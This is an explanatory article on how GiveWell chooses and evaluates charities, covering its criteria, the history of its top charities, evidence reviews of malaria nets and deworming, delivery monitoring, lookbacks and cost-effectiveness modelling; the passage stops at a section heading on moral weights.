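# How GiveWell evaluates charities: evidence, cost-effectiveness and room for more funding

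## What does GiveWell look for in a charity, and how have its criteria changed?

GiveWell is a US nonprofit that studies aid programs and directs donors' money to the ones it estimates will save or improve the most lives per dollar. It focuses on health and poverty in low- and middle-income countries. It publishes its research and is known mainly for its Top Charities, a short list of recommendations. By its own count, more than 150,000 donors have given over $2.6 billion to the organizations and grants it recommends.

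GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, charities rarely published useful information on whether their work succeeded, and the private foundations the friends asked refused to share what they had learned. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made the search a full-time project. They hoped that if even a small portion of individual donors followed good research, charities would begin to compete more on how much they helped people and less on marketing.

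Donors who checked charities in those years mostly looked at the overhead ratio, which compares spending on salaries and administration with spending on programs. GiveWell's *The worst way to pick a charity* (2009) likens this to choosing a doctor by the share of revenue spent on medicine. Charities largely decide for themselves what to count as overhead, and the pressure to keep it low discourages necessary spending. The ratio also doesn't measure results, so a charity can score well by putting 95 cents of every dollar into a program that does nothing. By then, GuideStar and Charity Navigator, the two most prominent sources of these figures, had agreed that donors needed more information.

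### From programs to grants

GiveWell evaluates programs before organizations because it considers the choice of program one of the most important influences on how much good an organization can do. A program is a kind of aid that many organizations could deliver, such as handing out malaria nets. Researchers do shallow reviews of many programs and spend more time on those that look more promising. For serious candidates, they publish an intervention report, which reviews the evidence for the program, its costs and its likely effects. Few programs reach the later stages. GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*, an announcement from August 2022, reports that about 350 programs were in the pipeline, about 60 were under active investigation, and about 15 of those 60 had a meaningful chance of ending in a grant.

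The evidence at this stage comes from academic research. According to GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2022), the only rigorous proof staff have found that an aid activity improves lives is in the academic literature, not in charities' evaluations of themselves. A charity's own data show only whether the nets or pills are reaching people as planned.

GiveWell then looks for organizations that run the best programs. In its first year it took open applications and reviewed 59 in global health and development. In 2009 staff went through the websites of more than 300 charities. Later GiveWell more often invited particular groups to apply. Researchers interview a candidate's staff, read its budgets and monitoring data, forecast its spending and often visit its work in the field. If the case for funding remains strong, GiveWell recommends a grant and publishes its reasons. It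 then monitors every grant against its initial expectations. For selected grants it also conducts a "lookback", a systematic review two to three years later that compares the original forecast with what the program delivered.

### The criteria and the donor they serve

The January 2020 version of GiveWell's *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2016) lists four requirements:

- Evidence of effectiveness: researchers have studied the program rigorously, ideally more than once, and the benefits should carry over to large populations.
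- Cost-effectiveness: the program does well on measures such as the cost per life saved.
- Room for more funding: extra money, beyond what the charity would raise without GiveWell's recommendation, would pay for something valuable.
- Transparency: the charity opens itself to a long investigation and accepts public discussion of its failures along with its successes.

The wording of GiveWell's criteria has changed more than the substance. GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) names three qualities, which are serving the global poor, running evidence-backed programs, and being "thoroughly vetted and highly transparent." Cost-effectiveness and room for more funding are not headings there, but neither was new in 2020. GiveWell was already looking for strong evidence and highly cost-effective activities in *Our Criteria* (2012), and for "concrete needs for more funds" in the list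 of recommendations it published that year.

In a larger early change, GiveWell stopped recommending charities that work in the United States. As late as 2011 it had recommended KIPP Houston, a group of charter schools. GiveWell made the change because the candidates working in poor countries had stronger evidence behind them and much lower costs per person.

GiveWell's 2020 criteria are for a "low-information donor", who cannot spend years learning enough about an organization and its field to make a good bet on thin published evidence. GiveWell therefore looked for charities that were "verifiably outstanding", with a case that relied as little as possible on debatable judgment calls. In its 2022 account of the process, GiveWell acknowledges that requiring strong evidence and a well-documented case can conflict with doing the most good, and that there may be many better opportunities that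 fail the criteria or that it does not know about.

In 2014, GiveWell handled riskier giving separately through the Open Philanthropy Project, which it ran with the foundation Good Ventures. The project was willing to fund political advocacy, scientific research and organizations with no track record. It became independent in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving.

### The list from VillageReach to New Incentives

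VillageReach, a nonprofit that works on getting vaccines and medicines to remote clinics, was GiveWell's top-rated charity for 2009, 2010 and much of 2011. GiveWell explained, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011), that VillageReach lost the top spot because it had received over $2 million through the recommendation and did not need more in the short term. GiveWell's *Top charities for holiday season 2011* (2011) replaced it with the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds insecticide-treated nets, followed by the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (later the SCI Foundation), which treats children for parasitic worms. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households, was a runner-up that year and took second place in 2012.

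In 2013 GiveWell suspended its recommendation of the Against Malaria Foundation, which could not arrange net distributions fast enough to spend its reserves. GiveWell's list then consisted of GiveDirectly and two deworming charities, one of them the newly added Deworm the World (Reflective Disequilibrium blog, 2013). The suspension was short, and in December 2014 two-thirds of the money that donors had left to GiveWell's discretion went to the Against Malaria Foundation (GiveWell grant table, 2021).

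By the time of *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016), four of GiveWell's seven top charities treated worms: the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, Deworm the World, the END Fund and Sightsavers. The same update added Malaria Consortium for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which is preventive medicine for young children during the months when malaria is at its worst. It also warned donors that the high expected value of deworming came from "a relatively low probability of very high impact." Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by its chance of happening, so a cheap program with a small chance of a very large benefit can have a higher expected value than a safer one.

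The development news outlet Devex reported that two more programs joined the list in 2017: Helen Keller International's vitamin A supplements and No Lean Season, which helped rural Bangladeshis travel for seasonal work. No Lean Season was off the list by 2020. The list reached nine in GiveWell's *Our recommendations for giving in 2020* (2020), which added New Incentives.

New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums when they bring infants for routine vaccinations, is an example of a charity that became a top charity after early support. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Changes to our top charity criteria"* records an early grant of $100,000 for its general costs, under a scheme that began in 2014 to develop future top charities. On GiveWell's recommendation, Open Philanthropy later funded a study of the program, which the research organization IDinsight ran from July 2018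 to February 2020. From the results, GiveWell estimated that the payments raised use of the vaccines by 22 percentage points and that the program cost $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved.

### The August 2022 change

By 2022 the list mixed programs that GiveWell was fairly sure of with programs it funded as good gambles. After asking for feedback, it concluded that most donors who consult such a list want high impact and high confidence together. It kept its four general criteria for all grants, and GiveWell added four conditions for Top Charities alone:

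- GiveWell has directed at least $10 million to the program in one grant, or $20 million over several, and has supported the organization's work on it for at least a year.
- The program has a high likelihood of significant impact, as opposed to a lower likelihood of enormous impact.
- The case for a grant typically rests on the good it does directly, and not on what GiveWell might learn from it.
- The program has funding gaps that clear GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar, which then stood at ten times the good done by giving the same money as cash.

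Five of the nine charities left. The four deworming programs failed the second condition: they cost very little and might raise children's incomes much later in life, but GiveWell thought the chance of that small. GiveDirectly failed the fourth. GiveWell used GiveDirectly's cash transfers as its yardstick, and estimated that the gaps at its other top charities were ten times as cost-effective. It was looking into benefits to neighbors of the people who received cash, but guessed that new research on them would change the estimate by a factor of about two, too little to alter its advice. (It has since raised its estimate for GiveDirectly.)

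GiveWell said that its opinion of the five charities it had removed had not changed. When a reader congratulated it on changing its mind about the deworming evidence, a GiveWell staff member corrected him, saying that the criteria had changed and that deworming programs could still receive grants. Green (2022), reporting for Devex, took the removal as an acknowledgment that the outcomes of deworming were too uncertain. Both accounts can be true, because GiveWell had published that uncertainty in 2016 and only the rule that made it disqualifying was new. GiveWell also told its board that it wanted a list that was easier to manage and clearer rules for adding and removing charities. GiveDirectly replied that the two organizations shared a goal but differed in strategy, and that its own purpose was to put poor people in control of how aid money is spent.

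GiveDirectly lost little in grants from GiveWell, because it had received no extra money at GiveWell's direction since 2015 apart from incentive payments to top charities. But the label itself could attract donations. In 2016, GiveWell expected donors other than Good Ventures to give about $27 million over the following months, and thought they would give $9 million of it based on the list as a whole, regardless of its specific advice on where money was most needed. From August 2022, GiveWell also stopped accepting donations on behalf of the five charities.

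Four charities remained, and they are still the whole list. The figures below are from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, as of September 2025.

| Organization | What it provides | Cost of delivery | Average cost per life saved, 2022–2024 | GiveWell's grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | Seasonal malaria medicine | About $7 per child | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
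| Against Malaria Foundation | Insecticide-treated nets | About $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | About $2 per child per year | $3,500 | Very strong |
| New Incentives | Cash for childhood vaccination | About $146 per infant | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |

Programs can earn the top grade with different kinds of evidence. Many consistent studies support nets and seasonal malaria medicine. New Incentives has one study, but it tested the same program that donors fund.

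Under its current criteria, last updated in May 2026, GiveWell looks for "a high likelihood of substantial direct impact". That phrase also covers the 2022 condition about learning, which now appears only in a footnote.

### Where the money goes now

In the 2022 announcement, GiveWell also opened the All Grants Fund, for donors willing to accept more risk. It can support any program that clears the cost-effectiveness bar, including Top Charities. One early candidate was the nonprofit Evidence Action's program to screen and treat pregnant women for syphilis, which GiveWell provisionally estimated to be 35 times as cost-effective as giving cash, far above the bar. GiveWell's older fund for Top Charities, the Maximum Impact Fund, became the Top Charities Fund that September. By the end of the year, the All Grants Fund was GiveWell's top recommendation to donors. A third fund, the Unrestricted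 Fund, covers GiveWell's own costs and further grants.

Most of the money GiveWell directs now goes to programs outside its Top Charities list. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, which covers February 2025 to January 2026, counts $427 million in funds directed, of which $303 million (71%) went to these other programs. Their share was 24% a year earlier, and this was the first time they received the majority. The number of grants rose from 55 to 128. The 128 included 25 grants, worth $53 million, made in response to cuts in government aid.

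The share varies from year to year. It was 37% in 2021 and did not rise steadily to 71%. Large grants can also distort a single year's figure, because GiveWell counts a multi-year grant in full when it commits the money. It approved a $96.3 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in December 2024, just before the 2025 count began. GiveWell attributes the shift to the Top Charities' particular funding needs that year and denies any meaningful change in its view of their quality. However, it has set out to widen its range, with new work on family planning and on raising incomes. Some money outside the list still goes to causes the list covers. Malaria received 39% of all funds directed, and more than half of that went to groups other than the two malaria charities on the list. GiveWell (2026) expects its total grantmaking to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026.

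As GiveWell's grants outside its top charities grow, its criteria are less useful to donors who want to check its work. In 2025 donors gave $154 million to the All Grants Fund and $126 million to the Top Charities Fund. GiveWell is often less certain about individual grants from the All Grants Fund, and donors to that fund are trusting the kind of judgment calls that the 2020 criteria were meant to minimize.

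### The root-causes objection

Some critics object to ranking aid by measured results at all. In 2018 fifteen economists, including the Nobel laureates Angus Deaton, James Heckman and Joseph Stiglitz, wrote in *The Guardian* that what they called the "aid effectiveness" craze leads people to ignore the root causes of poverty. GiveWell is a leading guide for effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. The philosopher Iason Gabriel discusses a related charge against the movement, that its methods are biased and lead it to mistaken conclusions about how to act. Researchers can test bed nets in randomized trials, but they cannot randomly assign a land reform or a new constitution, which happens once and to a whole country.

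An early GiveWell piece, *The root causes of poverty*, considers why some parts of the world have escaped poverty while others have not, and how donors could help more of them escape. In its 2020 criteria, GiveWell says that many people have tried to find and address root causes, but that their efforts have produced neither strong conclusions nor successful programs. It regards such work as speculative and best left to donors who can follow it closely. It adds that people who are free of malaria or worms are better able to change their own communities, and may understand the problems there better than outsiders do. Peter Singer (2018), who founded an organization that promotes effective charities, replied to the economists that waiting for political action could take a long time, and that spare money can help poor people lead better lives in the meantime.

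Direct aid crowds out reform only if the same money or effort would otherwise have gone into reform and achieved something there. GiveWell's reply addresses whether reform would have achieved anything, but not whether attention to measurable aid draws effort away from politics. On the charge of bias, GiveWell has moved somewhat toward its critics and now funds public health advocacy. It defends those grants by their expected value while accepting that they may achieve nothing. This advocacy still aims at particular health policies rather than the political and economic institutions that root-cause critics have in mind.

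## How does GiveWell decide whether a program works?

GiveWell explains its judgment of each program in an intervention report. It usually starts with randomized controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign people or places to receive a program or not, then compare the results. A meta-analysis pools the trials' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. GiveWell then adjusts the pooled figure in two ways. GiveWell's internal validity adjustment accounts for the chance that the studies' estimates are wrong even for the people studied. Its external validity adjustment accounts for differences between the people and program in the studies and those that a grant will support.

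### Malaria nets

Insecticide-treated nets have some of the best evidence of any program GiveWell funds. Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018), in *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, reviewed 23 RCTs for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The trials ran between 1985 and 2002. Twelve compared treated nets with no nets, the comparison GiveWell uses. Deaths from all causes among children under five fell by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%) in the five trials that measured them. Malaria cases fell by 45% (36% to 52%) in the five trials that counted them, only one of which was also among the five that measured deaths.

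GiveWell starts from the 45%. The effect of nets on all child deaths depends on how many of those deaths malaria causes, which differs from place to place, so the fall in malaria cases is easier to apply elsewhere. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the steps for Uganda:

| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in malaria cases where trials handed out nets | | 45% |
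| Effect on people who slept under the nets | divide by 0.70 | 64% |
| Insecticide resistance | minus 11% | 57% |
| Internal validity | times 0.95 | 54% |
| External validity | times 0.95 | 51% |

GiveWell first adjusts the figure upward. The trials counted everyone who was offered a net, but only about 70% slept under one, so the effect on actual users must have been larger. GiveWell accounts for unused nets later by assuming that people use 63% of the nets they receive. That is a little lower than in the trials, some of which sent staff to people's homes to encourage use.

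GiveWell estimates that, because of resistance, the standard insecticide now kills Ugandan mosquitoes at 38% of the rate in the original trials. It attributes 73% of a net's protection to the insecticide and 27% to the physical barrier, so a standard net keeps about 55% of its original effect (0.73 × 0.38 + 0.27). However, the Against Malaria Foundation planned to buy nets with an additive that restores almost all of the lost protection in the 82% of areas where it works, which reduces the average loss to 11%.

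GiveWell takes off 5% for internal validity because published studies in general are more likely to overstate an effect than to understate it. It has no particular complaint about the quality of these trials. The external validity adjustment is also small, because GiveWell adjusts separately for resistance, net use and wear. GiveWell assumes that deaths from malaria fall by the same proportion as cases, which is supported by two trials that found a 44% fall in severe malaria. It therefore estimates that a Ugandan child who sleeps under a net has about half the risk of dying from malaria while the net gives full protection. GiveWell estimates that full protection lasts for two of the three years between campaigns.

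All of this relies on trials that ended more than twenty years ago. In 2026 GiveWell checked the result against recent data before making its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Provinces there hold net campaigns at different times, so staff could use a national household survey to compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after one. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, child mortality was 16% lower among those born in the year after a campaign. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14% in these areas. The match is encouraging but imprecise, because the confidence interval for the 16% includes a small rise in deaths (p = 0.107). The groups born after a campaign, taken together, did differ significantly from those born before (p = 0.021).

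The survey was more informative about how long nets last. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that over 80% of infants slept under a net in the months after a campaign, about 50% two years later and roughly 20% after three years. GiveWell decided to fund campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five high-risk provinces.

Part of the case for nets is much weaker. Depending on the location, GiveWell attributes 25% to 40% of their modeled benefits to higher income later in life. The evidence is two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns, and GiveWell discounts their combined result by 70%. Almost the whole case for deworming depends on evidence of this kind.

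### Deworming

In a mass deworming program, schools or health workers give pills to every child without testing for worms, because the treatment costs less than a diagnosis. GiveWell's *Combination Deworming (Mass Drug Administration Targeting Both Schistosomiasis and Soil-Transmitted Helminths)* (2013), last updated in 2025, puts the cost at around $0.50 per person treated. The pills kill worms, but it is much less clear that this makes the average child healthier, since many infections are light and cause no symptoms.

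Cochrane's 2015 review of treatment for intestinal worms found no effect on height, cognition or school performance. A 2017 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes similar reviews of social programs, found the same. David Roodman, an adviser to GiveWell, compared three reviews and concluded that they pointed to a weight gain of about 0.1 kg. Experts recommend different policies based on this evidence. According to *Meta-Analysis and Public Policy* (Croke, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), the World Health Organization recommends mass treatment where more than 20% of people have worms, while Cochrane's reviewers recommend treating only those known to be infected.

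GiveWell was interested in a different outcome, the income of treated children once they grew up. Its evidence on this came mainly from one experiment, which the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published in 2004. They split 75 primary schools in Busia, in western Kenya, into three groups that started deworming in 1998, 1999 and 2001. They assigned the schools to groups from an alphabetical list, a method GiveWell considers similar to randomization. Absence from school fell by about 25%, but test scores did not improve.

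In 2015 a group of epidemiologists, including Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey, published two reanalyses of the data. After they corrected coding errors, the study no longer showed a clear benefit to attendance at untreated schools several kilometers away. The evidence for better attendance at the treated schools also weakened when they analyzed each year separately. Miguel and Kremer acknowledged errors, but replied that the gain at treated schools survived the corrections and that splitting the data by year made a real effect harder to detect. The dispute, which people in the field called the "worm wars", had limited bearing on GiveWell's recommendation because it was about attendance and the reanalyses did not examine adult income.

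Researchers surveyed the same children about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. They compared the first two groups of schools with the third, whose pupils had on average 2.41 fewer years of deworming. At ten years, Baird and colleagues (2016) found that the treated group worked and earned substantially more, largely because more of them had moved into manufacturing. A five-year follow-up had found little or no effect on work. Hamory and colleagues (2021) added the twenty-year survey. GiveWell pools the three rounds and gets an effect of 0.109 on the logarithm of income or consumption, a gain of roughly 11%.

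That is a remarkable return on a few pills, and GiveWell does not take it at face value. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) lists the grounds for doubt: there is little other good evidence, nobody knows how deworming would raise income, and the effect is unexpectedly large. GiveWell therefore begins with a prior, meaning the effect it would have expected without the Kenyan result. From what is known about deworming's effects on health and other possible routes to higher income, it sets this at about 1%. The trial moves the estimate up slightly, to about 1.4%. In the model this appears as a "replicability adjustment" of 13%:

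0.109 × 0.13 ≈ 0.014

The 13% is GiveWell's best guess at how much of the effect would appear if someone ran a perfect version of the experiment under the same conditions. It is an average, and could reflect a small chance of a large effect and a large chance of almost none.

GiveWell's second discount is for external validity. Worm infections in Busia were extraordinarily heavy during the study, partly because of El Niño, and most programs today treat children with far fewer worms. GiveWell therefore multiplies the benefit by the ratio of the worm burden in each program's area to the burden in Busia.

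The program could still be cost-effective after both discounts because it is so cheap. Suppose an adult would otherwise live on $1,000 a year, a round number for illustration. A gain of 1.4% is $14 a year. GiveWell assumes that the gain starts eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years, for a total of $560. If children in a new area have a tenth of Busia's worm burden, the total falls to $56, before any allowance for the long wait. Two or three years of pills cost a dollar or two. Based on reasoning like this, GiveWell kept deworming charities on its list until its criteria changed in 2022.

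The arithmetic is sound, but one percentage point of the 1.4% comes from the prior, which GiveWell set before looking at the Kenyan data. Someone who started out expecting almost nothing from deworming would end up with a much lower figure, and the data are too noisy to settle who is right.

### Does the income gain fade?

In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on how happy people say they are, tried to replicate GiveWell's deworming model. In *Deworming and decay*, the institute noted that GiveWell assumed the income gain stayed the same for 40 years, while in the surveys the effect on log earnings fell from 0.234 at ten years to 0.069 at fifteen and 0.039 at twenty. GiveWell had treated these figures as three noisy measurements of one constant effect.

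GiveWell credited the Institute and changed the model. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* why the change was small. The surveys measured slightly different things each time. At ten years, a quarter of the sample was still in school, and researchers did not count farm profits until the next round. Cohen also skimmed ten other long-term studies of childhood programs and conditions. Three suggested that effects shrink over time, two suggested that they grow, and five were mixed. He gave 50% weight to a real decline and 50% to the earlier interpretation.

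To model a real decline, Cohen applied the replicability adjustment to each survey separately, using combined figures for earnings and consumption:

| Years after treatment | Measured effect (log income or consumption) | Share kept | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

He then extended the trend to year 40. The total benefit in present value, which gives later gains less weight, came to 0.093, compared with 0.115 if the effect is constant. The average of the two is about 10% lower than the constant-effect figure.

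In this table, the measured effect falls by almost three-quarters, but the adjusted gain falls by less than a fifth. Because GiveWell is skeptical of the estimates, it adjusts them all toward the same 1%, which shrinks the decline as well as the effect. Cohen acknowledges that a prior that effects fade over time would have produced a steeper cut. In a comment on the post, a member of the Institute called the update a clear improvement but said the analysis still relied on judgment about a single noisy study. Another survey of the Kenyan group is underway. By December 2024, GiveWell was no longer expanding its deworming grants and was helping partners wind down some programs it thought unlikely to be cost-effective.

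### Checking delivery

Good trials are little help if a charity fails to deliver what they tested, so charities collect monitoring data to show that they are delivering it. The Against Malaria Foundation typically surveys households 9, 18 and 27 months after a distribution, and pays a local firm to revisit some of them. New Incentives tracks how many infants stay in its vaccination program. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), 89% were still enrolled for the third dose of a main vaccine, both during the program's trial and afterwards, as the program grew from about 70,000 children a year to 1.5 million. The same monitoring also found repeat enrollments, in which a caregiver signs up the same child twice to collect more money. GiveWell estimates that these rose from 5% in 2020 to about 11% in 2023. To detect them, New Incentives now compares photographs and looks for the scar that the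 tuberculosis vaccine leaves.

A charity's own figures are sometimes badly wrong. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar on its past grants, describes an Evidence Action program that puts chlorine dispensers beside village water points. GiveWell had expected about half of the people nearby to use them. An unrelated study in Kenya then found much lower use than Evidence Action's surveys had, so GiveWell paid an outside group to follow the same survey protocol in the same places. It now thinks about one person in six was chlorinating their water, a third of what it had expected. GiveWell's staff think Evidence Action's surveyors had departed from the written protocol, mainly in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests, and that several small biases compounded into a large one.

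Honest surveyors can also miss people. GiveWell sent researchers to shadow survey teams in Uganda and Nigeria. The teams worked long days under time pressure, which made them more likely to skip homes that were hard to reach. The program may have missed those homes too, in which case the survey overstates the program's coverage. GiveWell now has guidelines that include GPS tracking and checks on a random sample of interviews. In Burkina Faso, it is paying for dried-blood tests to learn whether caregivers give children the second and third doses of malaria medicine at home. GiveWell's *How We're Scaling Our Impact* describes a wider move toward paying independent research organizations to collect data.

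### Two lookbacks

GiveWell published its first two lookbacks in 2025. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* reports that one grant did much better than forecast and the other much worse.

The first was a $17 million grant to New Incentives. GiveWell had forecast that it would avert 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900. The program had cost about $20 per child enrolled instead of $40, probably because of its larger scale, savings by the charity and a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency. GiveWell raised its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness in the first three states from 11 to 25 times that of cash transfers.

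The second was a $7.5 million grant for Helen Keller Intl to expand its vitamin A program into five more Nigerian states. GiveWell had forecast that the first two years of spending would avert 2,200 deaths and now estimates 450. The charity delivered about as many capsules as planned, but GiveWell had overestimated the need for them. It had assumed that 25% of children in Nigeria lacked vitamin A, then cut this to 14% after a newer national survey. It had also guessed that only 5% would get the capsules without Helen Keller's help, and now puts that at about 45% in these states. With today's estimates, GiveWell would have funded two of the five states. Helen Keller had already pulled out of two others because of GiveWell's low estimates, and the withdrawal upset the state governments.

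Staff produced both outcomes by rerunning the cost-effectiveness model with newer data, not by counting lives saved. A lookback can therefore reveal a wrong price or a wrong guess about need, but not an error in something the model still assumes, such as how well vaccines work in northern Nigeria. GiveWell also found an error in its calculations less than two weeks after publishing the results. It had underestimated the deaths averted by all its funding for New Incentives, and raised the total from about 27,000 to 45,000. Of its 21 specific predictions about the program, 8 proved accurate.

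Grants that help a government do something it already wants to do are even harder to judge. The nonprofit Results for Development worked with Tanzania's health ministry to keep clinics stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. Availability rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. To estimate what would have happened without the grant, GiveWell tracked medicines the grant did not target. Their availability also rose, but more slowly, which is some evidence that the help made a difference.

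### Old trials and new ones

GiveWell has also tried to check the original trials. Reanalysis can overturn a result. Roodman reexamined a study that linked childhood vaccination in India to higher adult income, and concluded that inflation during the survey best explained the finding. In 2024 GiveWell paid the Institute for Replication to seek the data behind its four Top Charities. *Trying to Reproduce the RCTs Behind Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2025) reports that the Institute listed 182 papers from four meta-analyses and emailed 115 authors. The ten who replied had worked on 41 of the papers between them. Nobody who had worked on the net or seasonal malaria medicine trials answered. Most of the vitamin A researchers who replied said that their trials were too old to reproduce. One said that records from the 1980s were on physical cards and that rodents may have eaten some of them.

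This is not evidence that the trials were wrong. Pryce and colleagues judged the net trials to be at low risk of bias on most measures, and many separate teams found similar effects. But GiveWell has not assessed each of those trials itself, and it may never be able to redo the calculations for the older ones. It plans to concentrate on newer studies, and may offer to pay researchers for the time spent finding their data.

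GiveWell can also pay for new studies. *How does research affect philanthropy?*, a set of slides by Brown, a GiveWell program officer, gives an example of how it values one. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a program 11 times as good as cash. If it did, GiveWell would move $10 million a year to that program, for ten years, from programs 10 times as good as cash. The switch would be worth as much as $10 million of extra cash transfers a year, or $3 million after allowing for the 30% chance, which makes $30 million over the decade. The same $2 million spent directly on a program 10 times as good as cash would be worth $20 million. The trial is therefore worth more, at least before discounting for the delay, even though it probably won't change which programs GiveWell funds.

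In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, mainly to gain information. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* describes several projects of this kind. GiveDirectly is testing three variations on its cash transfers, one of which adds footbridges so that remote villages can reach markets. In India, a survey in six cities measured how much iron-fortified flour people eat, and GiveWell used the results in deciding to renew its support for the charity Fortify Health. In Bauchi, Nigeria, a large RCT is testing door-to-door delivery of oral rehydration solution, a cheap treatment for diarrhea. Early results suggest that 3,000 distributors reached about 80% of households with young children and that use of the treatment rose. GiveWell is considering whether to fund this delivery on a larger scale.

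## How does GiveWell turn evidence into a cost-effectiveness figure?

GiveWell uses a cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA), a spreadsheet model, to produce one figure for the good a program does per dollar. For example, a CEA takes evidence that a net halves a young child's risk of dying from malaria and estimates how much good $1 million of nets would do, and whether the money would do more good if given out as cash. GiveWell calls these analyses the single most important input into its grant recommendations, but describes their results as "extremely rough."

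### The 2011 error

In its early years, GiveWell relied largely on figures from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation. The report put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. At that cost, deworming was the second most cost-effective intervention in global health, behind hygiene promotion.

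GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how staff corresponded with six scholars for months until they obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure, and then found five errors in it. Nearly all of the benefit came from one symptom of roundworm, a lasting impairment of children's thinking. The spreadsheet used the number of children at risk of the symptom as the number who had it, which overstated the problem by a factor of 20, and applied the rate to the wrong population, which overstated it by a further factor of about five. The severity score was 0.463, not far below the score for blindness, instead of 0.024, because a published table had switched two entries. Correcting all five errors raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY.

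GiveWell thought this too harsh, partly because the calculation left out long-term effects. Its own best guess was $30 to $80. But both GiveWell and an article in *The Lancet* had cited the original figure, which nobody could have checked without the spreadsheet. GiveWell later suggested that the mistake was harder to notice because of the unit, since few people can sense when a cost per DALY is wrong. GiveWell (2017) says that it now does its own analysis for any grant it is seriously considering, and publishes the details if it recommends the grant.

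### One net campaign, row by row

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to deliver nets in Ituri, a province of the DRC. GiveWell published a short version of the model, and the right-hand column below shows the arithmetic through to deaths averted.

| Input | Best guess | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | 400,000 children |
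| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 300,000 more children protected |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | About 450,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria, under five | 1.1% | About 5,000 deaths expected |
| Fall in malaria deaths | 50% | 2,500 deaths averted |
| Cost per death averted | | $3,800 |

A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a page on an earlier grant that bought the 4.4 million nets for this campaign. The cost per child in the first row is much higher because it divides the whole cost among young children, although people of all ages use the nets and some nets go unused. GiveWell also counts the full cost of buying and delivering each net, although the new grant pays only for delivery, because otherwise it would credit the same deaths averted to both grants.

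To compare averting these deaths with other benefits, GiveWell converts everything into units of value. One unit is the good done by doubling one poor person's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, for a year. In its model for nets in Nigeria, GiveWell assigns 116 units to averting the death of a child under five, so averting 2,500 deaths is worth 290,000 units. GiveWell's benchmark, a standard for the good done by giving cash, is about 0.0033 units per dollar before rounding. At that rate, $9.6 million would produce about 32,000 units. The campaign is therefore about 9 times as cost-effective as the benchmark ("9x"). At $5,000 per death averted, the same calculation gives 7x.

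That counts only the deaths of young children, which make up 63% of the benefits in the model. Deaths averted among older people add 17%, and higher incomes later in life add 21%. Dividing 9 by 0.63 gives about 14x for all three. GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and downsides that it can only estimate roughly, and subtracts 25% for problems with delivery, 1% for "leverage" (changes in what others spend) and 4% for the chance that another funder would have paid:

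14.3 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 16

The delivery discount was only 4% in Nigeria but is much larger in Ituri, where insecurity limits monitoring and GiveWell expects more nets to go missing. Other inputs are compromises, such as the estimate of net use in Ituri. An outside group had ranked Ituri low among DRC's provinces because surveys showed that few people there used nets. GiveWell thought the latest survey had probably taken place just before or during a campaign, when people's old nets had worn out. It wasn't sure, so it lowered its estimate of net use by 15%.

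GiveWell gives a range for each main input, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and shows how the result would change at either end. Varying the effect of nets on malaria deaths, which comes from the trials, moves the result between 13x and 19x, while varying the malaria death rate moves it between 6x and 25x. GiveWell is much less sure how many children malaria kills in Ituri than how well nets protect them.

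Estimates of malaria deaths have long differed. For 2015, the World Health Organization put malaria deaths in Africa at 394,000, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation put them at about 630,000. For its much larger DRC grant in 2026, GiveWell averaged three estimates of child mortality and attributed 56% of the deaths to malaria, directly or indirectly (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). As a check, it cites a study of tissue from 294 young children who died in Sierra Leone, which found that malaria contributed to 43% of the deaths. GiveWell's own estimate for Sierra Leone is also 56%. The study supports the view that malaria is a leading cause of death in such places, but if the true share in DRC were also 43%, the benefits of nets there would be about a quarter smaller.

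### Where the moral weights come from

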